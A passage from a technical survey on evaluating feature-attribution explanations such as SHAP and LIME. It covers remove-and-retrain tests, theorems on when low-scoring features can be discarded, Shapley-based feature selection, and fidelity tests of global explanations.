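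Hama and colleagues found similar reversals in tabular data. Their model predicted the invariant mass of two electrons from 16 measurements of a particle collision. They started from a reference input and inserted the measurements of a real collision, beginning with those that, according to an explanation, would raise the prediction most. Higher scores mean the prediction rose faster.

| Explanation | Similar collision as reference | Random collision | Average values |
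|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18.5 | 30.4 | 23.5 |
| LIME | 17.3 | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| Input × gradient | 7.6 | 14.7 | 21.6 |

SHAP came first with all three references, but LIME and input × gradient swapped ranks when the reference was each feature's average. No real collision looks like that reference, since each particle's charge is either +1 or −1 and the average charge is close to zero. Mixing two real collisions can also produce strange inputs. For one random pair, the score was over 150, although every collision in the dataset had a mass between 2 and 110.

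Picard and colleagues compared baselines and found that those that removed more information generally produced images that were more unusual to the model. Using a generative model to fill the gap does not solve this problem. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a good explanation marks the snow, but the generative model replaces it with more snow. The prediction stays the same, so the test penalises a correct explanation. The rest of the picture plays the same role here as x₂ in the hospital example.

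They instead search for an image that produces zero activity just before the classifier's final layer, and use its pixels as the baseline. This gave a better balance between removing information and keeping the images familiar. The baseline differs for each model, because a plain grey or black image that looks empty to a person may still lead a classifier to a confident prediction.

### Remove And Retrain

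Another solution is to make the altered inputs familiar by training on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced Remove And Retrain (ROAR), which works as follows:

1. Train an image classifier and compute a local explanation for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour.
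3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels, training five classifiers each time.
5. Compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

Removing the features that a better explanation ranks as most important should lower accuracy more, but the size of the fall depends on whether the classifier is retrained. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original classifier was 76.7% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced this to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall was therefore not caused by the loss of information needed to classify the images.

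Hooker and colleagues first checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were related to the label. They removed the 12 unrelated features first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, as if the related features had been removed first. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 unrelated features were gone.

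The check is less decisive than it looks because all 16 features contained a shared source of noise, and a linear model can use the unrelated features to subtract that noise from the informative ones. If the original model did this, it depended on the unrelated features, and the test without retraining correctly detected that dependence. ROAR correctly identified which features were needed to predict the label.

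In their main experiments, Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. Three widely used methods, including Integrated Gradients, did worse than choosing pixels at random at every level of removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute gradients for several noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares and VarGrad takes their variance.

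### What retraining can hide or reveal

ROAR evaluates a new model, not the one the explanation describes. In the hospital example, the new model switches to x₂, so a correct explanation that names x₁ gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues recommend first masking any inputs that the original model is known to ignore. With x₂ masked, retraining without x₁ would raise the error by 1, as it should. But the tester would already have to know which features the model ignores, and the explanation is often meant to provide that information. Hooker and colleagues also recommend testing many levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of some information has been removed.

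Removing different features from each input creates a further problem, because the pattern of missing features can reveal the class. Suppose an explanation of a lender's model ranks income first for people who repay and age first for people who default. After the tester removes each person's top feature, a missing income identifies everyone who repaid. The new model could be perfectly accurate without using any of the remaining values, and the explanation would fail ROAR. In photographs, the outline of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. Covert and Lee show an example in which the outline and background suggest an insect.

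Testing a global ranking instead means removing the same columns from every row, as Covert and colleagues did in their retraining test of SAGE. The pattern of missing values is then identical in every row and contains no information about the label. ROAR's results for images therefore don't apply directly to global rankings, though the problems of a changed model and redundant features still do.

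Cai and colleagues identify another leak, which depends on the signs of the scores. Suppose a word occurs in 30 of 100 complaints and 60 of 100 favourable reviews. It counts as evidence for a favourable review, so its score is positive in favourable reviews and negative in complaints. Removing the words with the highest scores deletes it from the favourable reviews only, so the new model can use it to recognise complaints. Ranking words by the absolute size of their scores, as mean absolute SHAP does, would avoid this.

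This may explain part of the 2018 result, since SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce no negative scores. Squaring their scores made the three failing methods slightly better than random, but not nearly as good as those two.

Cai and colleagues also tried keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three small image datasets under this test, whereas it did worse than random under ROAR. They treat this as evidence for the new test because theory suggests that Integrated Gradients should rank first. The evidence is weak, because a test chosen for confirming the theory cannot also check it. Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the highest-scoring pixels and found that it hardly distinguished between methods.

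### Better scores from less information

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) objects that an explanation can improve its ROAR score while losing information about the model. It argues from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring a heatmap without using the model or the image therefore can't make it more informative about the model.

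They give a counterexample in which x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips and the label equals x₁. An explanation names x₁ for one kind of model and x₂ for another, each half of the time. Removing the named feature leaves x₁ in place in half of the cases, so a new model can still predict some labels. If the explanation instead always names x₁, whatever the model, removing x₁ leaves the new model guessing. This is the best possible ROAR result, but the explanation no longer contains any information about the model.

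The results were similar for real heatmaps. Song and colleagues compared plain and blurred heatmaps on three image datasets, using nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. One form of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. The numbers were 78 and 76 for ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such distortions.

The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels contain similar information. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained model with 71% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same total size left it with 28%. Neither choice used the model. Columns in a table have no spatial neighbours, but a ranking that happens to place correlated columns next to each other could gain a similar advantage.

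Redundancy may also explain why ROAR revealed so little when Hama and colleagues applied it to regression. They used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to rank the features of the collision data and of a dataset of house prices in Bangalore. The loss rose almost linearly as they removed more features, so removing the features ranked as important increased it about as much as removing the others. Ranking by signed scores also did nearly as well as ranking by absolute scores, although a feature can reduce the loss whether it raises or lowers the prediction. Either the rankings were wrong about which features were important, or the other features could replace the important ones. The second possibility is plausible for the collision data because only eight of its 16 features are independent.

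### Retraining less, or only once

Cai and colleagues propose a faster test that stays closer to the original model. They keep the top-ranked pixels, freeze the network's hidden layers, and retrain only the final layer, which predicts a class from the hidden layers' output. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the hidden layers are frozen, they can't learn to extract information that the original model didn't use.

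Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, instead train the model further just once, before looking at any explanation, on inputs with random parts missing, up to a set limit. To test an explanation, they remove a random selection of the features it ranks highly, within the same limit. The test inputs therefore resemble those in the extra training, and the random masks used in that training cannot reveal the class.

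To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to reasonable explanations, so they knew the correct order from best to worst. They then measured how well each test recovered that order, on a scale where −1 is perfect and +1 is the exact reverse. For one kind of heatmap on a dataset of small photographs, removing important pixels gave scores of −0.60 for F-Fidelity, 0.81 for ordinary removal and 0.99 for ROAR. For sentences labelled by sentiment, however, ordinary removal recovered the order perfectly, so off-distribution inputs are not equally harmful everywhere.

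Even this lighter training can change which features a model depends on. In the hospital example, a model trained with x₁ sometimes missing would learn to use x₂ when x₁ is absent, although the original model never uses x₂.

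## Can a feature with a low global score safely be dropped?

People also remove features on purpose, to make a model easier to understand or reduce the compute it needs, and a global ranking seems to show which features are unnecessary. For example, *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting how well a model will perform after fine-tuning, started with 57 candidate features and kept 24, selected mainly by mean absolute SHAP.

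Whether a low score justifies dropping a feature depends on whether the same model will run without it or a new model will be trained on the remaining features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved what a low score implies when the model stays the same.

### When is a feature discardable?

They call a feature discardable over a set of inputs if changing that feature alone, while staying within the set, never changes the output. In symbols, feature i is discardable for the model f over the set 𝒳 if, for all a and b in 𝒳,

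$$a_{-i} = b_{-i} \;\Rightarrow\; f(a) = f(b)$$

where a₋ᵢ stands for all the features of a except i.

Whether a feature can be discarded can depend on the set of inputs considered. In the hospital table that records each patient's weight in two columns, no two real patients differ in only one of those columns. Over the real data, either column can therefore be discarded, even the one the model uses. Over all combinations of values, including contradictory ones, the column the model uses can't be discarded.

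### A zero score for a feature that determines the output

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a counterexample with two features and data that lie on a ring. They designed the model using linear programming, which was possible because SHAP scores are linear in the model's outputs. They required the score of x₁ to be zero at every data point and searched for a model that still depended on x₁.

Suppose the data consist of four equally common points on a ring, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the model is f = x₁(1 − 4x₂²). The table gives the model's output for every combination of x₁ and x₂ values, with the four data points in bold.

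| | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| x₂ = 0 | **−1** | 0 | **1** |
| x₂ = −1 | 3 | **0** | −3 |

On the real data, the output always equals x₁. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) differ only in x₁ and have different outputs, so x₁ cannot be discarded.

With marginal replacement, the SHAP score of x₁ is 0 at all four points. At (1, 0), for example, the calculation starts from the average output over the data, which is 0. If only x₁ = 1 is known, x₂ is 0 half of the time and 1 or −1 otherwise, so the expected output is ½(1) + ½(−3) = −1. If only x₂ = 0 is known, the expected output is 0. If both are known, the output is 1. The score is therefore ½[(−1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 0.

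The scores have to add up to the output, so x₂ gets a score of 1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (−1, 0), although its value is 0 at both points. Mean absolute SHAP is 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, even though x₁ is more useful for predicting the output on real data.

The outputs of 3 and −3 in the corners cause this. No real example lies in those corners, but marginal replacement creates inputs there whenever it combines x₁ from one example with x₂ from another. Conditional replacement never creates such inputs, and it gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0.

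An ordinary model is unlikely to cancel a feature's score this exactly, but partial cancellation could still make a score too low by accident, because training puts little constraint on outputs far from the data. Cancellation can also be deliberate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention earlier work that used the same weakness to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

### Scoring every combination of values

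Their solution is to compute the scores on the unreal combinations too. The extended support contains every combination of the values that the individual features take in the data. The extended distribution, μ*, draws each feature independently from its own column. They proved that

$$\phi_i(x) = 0 \text{ for all } x \text{ in the extended support} \iff i \text{ is discardable over the extended support}$$

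The extended support includes the real data, so a feature that passes this test can also be dropped on the real data. In the ring example, x₁ fails the test. Its scores are 2 or −2 at the four corners (−2 at (1, 1), for example), which make up a quarter of the extended distribution, so its mean absolute SHAP rises from 0 to 0.5.

Scores in practice are rarely exactly zero, so a further theorem covers small ones. It applies to models whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. Suppose the mean absolute SHAP of feature i is at most ε when both the examples being explained and the replacement values come from μ*. Then some function g that does not use feature i satisfies

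$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu^*}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right] < d^2\varepsilon$$

where d is the number of features.

Sampling from μ* only requires shuffling each column of the data table independently. The user then runs the usual SHAP software on the shuffled table and averages the absolute scores.

The proof splits a SHAP score into two averages over subsets of the other features. A_i f is the average expected output when feature i is known, B_i f is the average when it is unknown, and the score is A_i f − B_i f. If the score is zero everywhere, A_i f equals B_i f, which can't depend on feature i. But f itself might still depend on feature i, because the averaging in A_i could hide that dependence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rule this out by showing that the averaging is reversible and that reversing it never introduces a dependence on feature i, so f doesn't depend on it either. They use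 Lie algebra, which deals with operations whose order matters, because averaging over different sets of dependent features can give different results in different orders. One of the terms in A_i f, the one with all features known, is f itself with a weight of 1/d, so under μ* the averaging can't shrink any function to less than 1/d of its size. Reversing it therefore multiplies an error by at most d, and a squared error by at most d².

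### How small does the score have to be?

If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25 without using any features. The bound is therefore informative only if d²ε is below 0.25. With 30 features, ε must be below 0.25/900, or about 0.00028.

The proof contains a tighter bound than the theorem, d² times the mean squared SHAP score. The theorem replaces the squares with absolute values, which are at least as large because the scores lie between −1 and 1. The table shows how small a score has to be before each bound improves on a constant.

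| Features | Mean absolute SHAP | Root mean square SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.00028 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |

If one of a model's 30 features scores 0.001 or −0.001 on every example, the published bound is 0.9, which is useless. The tighter bound is 0.0009, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.03. It is therefore better to average the squared scores when using this result.

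The bound needs the factor d² for some models. Suppose 30 independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model outputs 1 if an even number of them are −1 and 0 otherwise. If any one feature is dropped, the best prediction is a constant 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. Each feature's score is only 1/60 or −1/60, because the 30 features equally share the difference of 0.5 between the output and its average. The tighter bound is 900 × (1/60)² = 0.25, which equals the true error.

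Few real models behave like this. When the columns are independent, SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved, so the factor is only k² for a model whose interactions involve at most k features. If a model only adds up effects of single features and pairs, the factor is 4, however many features it has.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved a version of the bound for KernelSHAP, the most popular method of approximating SHAP values, which fits a linear regression to the model's outputs for sampled subsets of features. The bound becomes d²(ε + η), where η is the gap between the computed global score and the value it would approach with unlimited data. It holds even if KernelSHAP's scores are far from the exact ones. But because η is also multiplied by d², a sampling error of 0.0003 is enough to make the bound uninformative with 30 features.

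We can also check more directly whether feature i can be dropped. Under μ*, the best function without feature i is the average of f over random values of that feature. We can measure its squared error by shuffling the feature's column once more and halving the mean squared change in the predictions. This takes two model runs per row and needs no bound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better methods for eliminating features. They aimed to find out when a practice scientists already follow is sound.

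### From shuffled rows to real ones

The theorem limits the error on shuffled data, which may differ a lot from the real data. Shuffling makes the features independent, which changes the population that the explanation describes.

Suppose two columns are exact copies and take 100 equally common values. Real rows then use only 100 of the 10,000 possible combinations, so only 1% of shuffled rows look like real ones. An average squared error of 0.0009 across all shuffled rows could come entirely from an average squared error of 0.09 on that realistic 1%. Only an error of exactly zero carries over to the real data without this problem. Otherwise, it is worth comparing the reduced model's predictions with the original model's on real examples.

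A low shuffled score can show that the model hardly uses a feature, but a high one doesn't show that the feature is needed. In the hospital table, the column that the model uses scores 0.80 on shuffled data, although the other column could replace it for every real patient. In the ring example, x₂ scores 0.5 both before and after shuffling, although it can be discarded over the real data.

This caution is useful when dropping several features at once. Over the real data, either weight column can be dropped alone, but not both. Features that can each be dropped alone over the extended support can also be dropped together. If their scores are small but not zero, the squared error under μ* from dropping all of them is at most the sum of the errors from dropping each alone.

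### Choosing features for a new model

A new model can learn to use whatever features remain, so its performance depends on how much information about the outcome they contain. The old model's feature scores can be a poor guide to that. Suppose the old model is f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 0.6x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are copies of a patient's weight, x₃ is an independent measurement, and all three are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Mean absolute SHAP with marginal replacement is then 0.40 for each weight column and 0.48 for x₃. Someone who keeps only the top-scoring feature will keep x₃, which can explain 26% of the variance in the old model's output, even though either weight column could explain 74%.

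Scores based on performance can fail too. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) gives an example where the outcome is the sum of three independent features, A, B and C, plus noise. A fourth feature, S, is the sum of A, B and C plus separate noise. The table shows the share of the outcome's variance that a linear regression can explain.

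| Features used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| A | 0.25 |
| S | 0.56 |
| A and B | 0.50 |
| A and S | 0.58 |
| A, B and S | 0.63 |
| A, B and C | 0.75 |
| All four | 0.75 |

The Shapley values of these numbers are 0.26 for S and 0.16 for each of the others. The three highest-ranked features are therefore S and any two of the others, which together explain 0.63, while A, B and C explain 0.75. Dropping S from the full set does not reduce the amount explained, but dropping any other feature reduces it by 0.12.

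No other ranking would solve this. S is the best single feature and is in the best pair, but it isn't in the best set of three. Going further down a ranking adds features without removing any, so a ranking can't give the best set of every size.

The example doesn't apply to every kind of SHAP score. A regression that has learned the correct weights doesn't use S, so marginal replacement gives S a score of zero. A model trained on limited data might still rely on S, because S is the best single predictor.

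Starting with all the features and repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring one has the same problem. In another of Ma and Tourani's examples, two features together predict a yes-or-no outcome with 90% accuracy, and a third, which influences the outcome only through those two, adds nothing. Yet the third has a Shapley value of 0.22, while the other two have 0.09 each. Removing one of those two lowers the accuracy to 86%.

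*Feature Importance* (2023) criticises the reasoning behind such scores. Shapley's axioms concern a player's contribution to every possible team, but it is unclear why a feature's importance should depend on every possible smaller model. S earns most of its score in models that lack at least one of A, B and C, and those models are irrelevant to someone who has all three. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) also uses toy counterexamples to argue that the axioms can work against the goals of feature selection. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports a similar conflict for single predictions, where features irrelevant to the reason for a prediction can score higher than relevant ones.

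### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) scores each feature by its smallest contribution in any order of the features, instead of the Shapley average over all orders. In one of its examples, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so all three features look useful. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly leaves only X₃. The minimum also works in Ma and Tourani's four-feature example, where it is zero for S, which adds nothing to A, B and C, and about 0.02 for each of the others.

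This relies on an assumption that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, which is that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. Pure interactions can violate this. In the earlier example where the outcome is ZW plus noise, neither Z nor W reduces the squared error alone, so both have a minimum of zero and the method would drop the only two features that matter. It would also drop both copies of the patient's weight, since neither adds anything once the other is included.

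In simulations with 20 features, 3,000 examples and four formulas, MinShap chose the relevant features more accurately than three standard selection methods. One of these methods, a form of feature ablation called LOCO, tended to keep too many features. Repeating LOCO on random halves of the data brought it close to MinShap on three of the formulas but took much longer. None of the three methods ranked features by mean absolute SHAP, so the comparison doesn't show how much taking the minimum improves on that ranking.

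Counterexamples also can't show how often selecting features by Shapley scores goes wrong in practice, a question Ma and Tourani left open. *Strategic inputs* (2025) retrained models on the top 80% of features, ranked either by a Shapley-based method or by permutation importance. On classification tasks, accuracy fell by less than four per cent on average with both rankings, but permutation importance was more reliable for regression. The paper compared these models with ones that used every feature, so it doesn't show whether dropping a random fifth of the features would have been worse.

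Selecting features also makes later significance tests on the same data unreliable, because some features rank highly by luck. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing a feature's effect only with results that would have led to the same selection. It ranks features by a Shapley-weighted reduction in regression loss, which makes the test exact. Selecting features on one part of the data and testing them on another is simpler, but leaves fewer examples for each step.

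## Can the explanation reproduce the model's predictions?

The tests so far take features away from the model. Another kind of test keeps the inputs unchanged and uses the explanation to make predictions. If an explanation describes how a model works, someone who has only the explanation should be able to roughly predict the model's output for a new example. Fidelity is how closely these predictions match the model's, and accuracy is how closely they match the true labels.

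### From bars to curves

A bar chart of importance scores can't be tested this way. In the toy income model, the bars of 10 and 5 aren't enough to calculate anyone's prediction, because they leave out the average prediction and the effect of each feature value.

A curve that gives a feature's contribution at each of its values is enough. We can make one by averaging the signed SHAP scores of everyone who shares a value. That gives +10 for people with a degree and −10 for people without one, and +5 or −5 for full-time or part-time work. Adding these to the average prediction of 30 gives a prediction for each kind of person:

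| Person | Model | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, full time | 50 | 45 |
| Degree, part time | 30 | 35 |
| No degree, full time | 20 | 25 |
| No degree, part time | 20 | 15 |

The curves' predictions are off by 5 for everyone, because one curve per feature can't express the interaction. The original SHAP scores add up to each prediction by definition, so their exact match isn't evidence in their favour.

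Suppose the true incomes are 45, 35, 25 and 15. The curves are then perfectly accurate and the model is off by 5, but the curves' fidelity to the model doesn't change. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that an explanation matches the model.

### Averaging local scores

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) ran this test on neural networks trained on five datasets. They turned the scores from two local methods into curves by averaging them at each value of a feature. One method was SHAP, and the other multiplied each feature's value by the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes with that feature. They also tried partial dependence, which sets a feature to the same value in every row and averages the resulting predictions. Finally, they trained curves directly to imitate the networks' outputs, building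 them from either small decision trees or splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces.

The table gives each method's fidelity error for networks with two hidden layers. This error is the root mean squared difference from the network's output, so lower is better.

| Curves | Bike rentals | Loan risk | Magic (telescope data) | Pneumonia | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
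| Trained, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Averaged SHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The trained curves had the lowest error on every dataset. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because their training minimises the same error that the test measures. Comparing datasets is more useful. For bike rentals, even the trained curves had an error of 0.92 in reproducing the network's output, while the network's own error on the true labels was only 0.38, so no method that uses one curve per feature was likely to do well. For loan risk, the trained curves came much closer to the network's output than the averaged SHAP scores did, so most of the SHAP error there must come from how the SHAP curves were made rather than from the limits of using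 one curve per feature.

Averaging also lost a lot of information. The SHAP scores for individual loans predicted the true labels with an error of 1.99, about the same as the network's 1.91, but averaging the scores raised the error to 5.10.

Curves that matched the network more closely didn't always predict the true outcomes better. For pneumonia, the averaged SHAP curves matched the network less closely than the trained curves, but they predicted the true outcomes at least as well, with an AUC of 82.3% compared with 82.1% and 82.2%. The choice of error measure also matters. For a smaller network trained on the telescope data, averaged gradients had a fidelity error of 35.4, compared with 1.3 for averaged SHAP, because 16 of the gradients had magnitudes above 1,000. The averaged gradients still had an AUC of 84.5%, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions.

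Curves can also reveal mistakes that a ranking can't. In the credit data, the prediction was supposed to fall as the time since a person last opened an account increased, but every method's curve rose. Tan and colleagues checked this on the network by giving everyone the same value for this feature and then raising it. The prediction rose for 70% of people.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found the opposite mismatch, high fidelity with poor accuracy, in a network that predicted medical insurance costs. A linear model trained to imitate the network explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in the true costs. The network itself explained 87% of the variance in costs, and an ordinary linear regression trained on the data explained 78%. The gap between the two linear models is odd because, apart from sampling noise, it can arise only if the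 network's errors are partly a linear function of the features, which more training would normally correct. The example shows that a close imitation can miss what makes a model accurate, but the gap might be smaller with a better-trained network.

### A few local models for everyone

A single curve must give the same contribution to everyone with the same feature value, but several simple models, each for a different part of the data, can give them different contributions. Two formulas reproduce the toy income model exactly: 30 + 20x₂ for people with a degree, and 20 for everyone else.

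ExplainReduce, which Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, introduced, looks for a small set of this kind among existing local explanations:

1. Choose some examples at random, 500 by default, and compute a local explanation for each. Every explanation has to be a small model that can make predictions for other examples, such as the linear model that LIME fits.
2. Run each local model on all of the chosen examples and record how far its predictions are from the original model's.
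3. Select a few local models, called proxies, one at a time. At each step, add the one that most reduces the average error or most increases coverage.
4. Match each example with the proxy that has the smallest error on it.

Coverage is the share of examples for which at least one proxy is close enough to the original model f:

$$C(S,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Bigl\{j : \min_{i \in S} \ell\bigl(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\bigr) \le \varepsilon\Bigr\}$$

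S is the set of proxies, gᵢ is the prediction of proxy i, ℓ measures the error and ε is the largest acceptable error. In the toy model, each formula covers half of the people, and together they cover everyone. Selecting proxies one at a time may miss the best set, but with five proxies it always reaches at least 67% of the best possible coverage. In tests on four datasets, it averaged at least 97%.

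Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on 12 datasets, including air quality, emissions from gas turbines and properties of molecules. On the three they discuss in most detail, five proxies predicted the model's outputs on new data at least as well as the full set of 500 local explanations. Local models picked at random were consistently worse than carefully selected ones, but only slightly. Much of the success therefore comes from redundancy among the local explanations. ExplainReduce also did at least as well as a single linear model and three other ways of combining local explanations, except on one dataset, where the one that merges rules did slightly better.

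New examples are harder because step 4 chooses the proxy using the original model's output, which isn't available to someone trying to predict it. Seppäläinen and colleagues instead choose a proxy by how close the new example is to earlier ones. With five proxies selected from 100 LIME explanations, the average error rose from 0.21 on the original examples to 0.31 on new ones for the gas turbines, and from 0.53 to 1.19 for the molecules. The method also isn't designed to give each proxy a connected region of the data, so a reader may have five simple formulas but no easy way to tell which one applies to a given example.

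In one case study, four proxies summarised a random forest that classified sprays of particles as coming from quarks or gluons. The proxies' formulas are plausible because they fit physical theory, for example by treating wider sprays as more gluon-like. But only the fidelity test shows whether they match the random forest's predictions.

### Rules built from important features

Rules state where they apply. CFIRE, a method from Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, builds them for each class that a model predicts:

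1. Collect the examples that the model puts in the class.
2. Compute a local explanation for each one, and mark a feature as important if it has more than 1% of the total absolute score.
3. Find sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of these examples. Keep a set only if adding any other feature would reduce the number of examples it fits. If age is important only where income is too, for instance, the method drops "age" and keeps "age and income".
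4. For each set, find the smallest range of each feature that includes all the examples where the whole set is important. If examples from other classes also fall within these ranges, use a decision tree to split them into narrower ones.
5. Select a small number of the resulting rules that together cover the class.

In one case, CFIRE produced two rules to explain a model that predicted whether people would give blood. Under the first rule, the model predicts a donation if the person last gave blood between 1 and 4 months ago and has given between 1,250 and 8,500 millilitres in total. Under the second, it predicts no donation if the total is between 250 and 4,250 millilitres. Some people fit both rules, and CFIRE then uses the one that has been right more often.

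Müller and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets and compared the rules with the networks' predictions on new examples. For each network, they built rules from SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients and kept the most accurate set. The table compares CFIRE with Anchors, which builds each rule around one example and was allowed as many rules as it needed. F1 reaches its maximum of 1 when the rules cover every example and always match the network.

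| Dataset | Classes | CFIRE: F1 | CFIRE: rules | Anchors: F1 | Anchors: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 2 | 0.93 | 4.4 | 0.90 | 5.6 |
| Home equity credit | 2 | 0.86 | 14.0 | 0.89 | 68.5 |
| Wine | 3 | 0.66 | 4.3 | 0.87 | 10.4 |
| Vehicle outlines | 4 | 0.55 | 19.5 | 0.61 | 36.6 |
| Dry beans | 7 | 0.91 | 34.5 | 0.87 | 64.0 |

CFIRE produced usable rules for every class for all but 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors failed to do so for 65 networks, or for 564 when it could use only as many rules as CFIRE. But when there were more than two classes, CFIRE's rules often didn't cover every input. On the wine data, its rules were right 85% of the time when they applied, but its F1 was lower, at 0.66, because some wines fit no rule.

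### Who the average leaves out

An explanation can have high average fidelity and still match the model's predictions poorly for some groups. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict house prices in California, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes, and then trained a linear model to imitate it. The linear model explained about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions for middle-income areas and for the richest tenth, but only 29% for the poorest tenth. Part of that drop could be because the network's predictions vary less in poor areas, since the measure compares the error with that variation.

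The linear model predicted prices much worse than the network in middle-income areas but better in the richest ones, even though its fidelity was nearly the same in both.

The same problem can occur within a single local explanation. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a local model agreed with the original much less closely near the example it was meant to explain than across the whole neighbourhood. The neighbourhood average was higher because most of the sampled points were farther from the example, where agreement was better.

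One remedy is to score a collection of local models by its worst member, as *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) does for models used in health care. If nine local models match the original 98% of the time and the tenth matches it 60% of the time, the average is about 94% but the score is 60%. The method covers as many examples as it can while keeping every local model's agreement with the original above a chosen minimum.

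A strict minimum can leave many examples without an explanation. For models with more than two classes, Li and colleagues reached 90% fidelity while covering 40–50% of the data, whereas existing global methods reached 70% while covering all of it. Li and colleagues' explanation therefore reproduces the prediction for only about 40% of all examples, compared with 70% for the existing methods. Fidelity figures are hard to compare without coverage, so *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting both and marking the regions where a global explanation is unreliable.

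### The right outputs from the wrong features

Fidelity compares outputs, so it doesn't measure whether an explanation computes them the same way the model does. For example, the hospital table records weight in both pounds and kilograms, so a formula based on pounds perfectly reproduces the predictions of a model that uses only kilograms.

The blood donation model shows how this can happen with real data. The rules above came from LIME, but Integrated Gradients led to different rules for the same network. These predict a donation if the total given is between 4,625 and 8,500 millilitres. They predict no donation based on the time since the last donation and a third feature, "Time", which the LIME rules don't use. Someone who reads the LIME rules would conclude that a recent donation makes the model predict another, but the Integrated Gradients rules use recency only to predict no donation.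 The F1 scores were 0.899 for LIME and 0.895 for Integrated Gradients, so the test gives almost no reason to prefer either set of rules.

Müller and colleagues also checked whether the local explanation for an example had marked the features in its rule as important. On a breast cancer dataset, rules built from LIME matched the network's predictions 96% of the time when they applied, but LIME had marked only 35% of their features on average. Rules built from SHAP matched the network about as often, and SHAP had marked 87% of their features on average. Rules can therefore predict a model's output well even after losing most of the information in the local explanations about individual examples.

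### Fidelity and readability

A more complex explanation can usually match a model more closely. Adding a term for the combination of a degree and full-time work would reduce the error of the toy curves from 5 to 0, but the explanation would be as complicated as the model. Tan and colleagues note that such terms also improve the match for real networks, but that readers no longer get one curve per feature and some plots need three or more dimensions.

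*Context-Adaptive Inference* describes the choice as minimising the explanation's error plus a weight times its complexity. The weight depends on who will read the explanation and what they need it for, so no experiment on the model can set it. For home equity credit, Anchors had an F1 of 0.89 and CFIRE 0.86, but Anchors used about 54 more rules. The extra rules might be worthwhile for software that checks decisions automatically, but a loan officer would probably prefer CFIRE's 14 rules.

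## Do global scores match effects that are known or measured directly?

Two sets of rules for the same blood donation network reproduced its predictions about equally well but relied on different features. Choosing between them requires independent knowledge of how each feature affects the output. If a model is simple enough, its formula shows these effects. For a complex model, an experiment can change a feature inside it and measure how the output changes.

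### Reading the right answer from the formula

Logistic regression predicts the probability P of a class from a weighted sum of the features. The probability doesn't split into one part per feature, but the logarithm of the odds does:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

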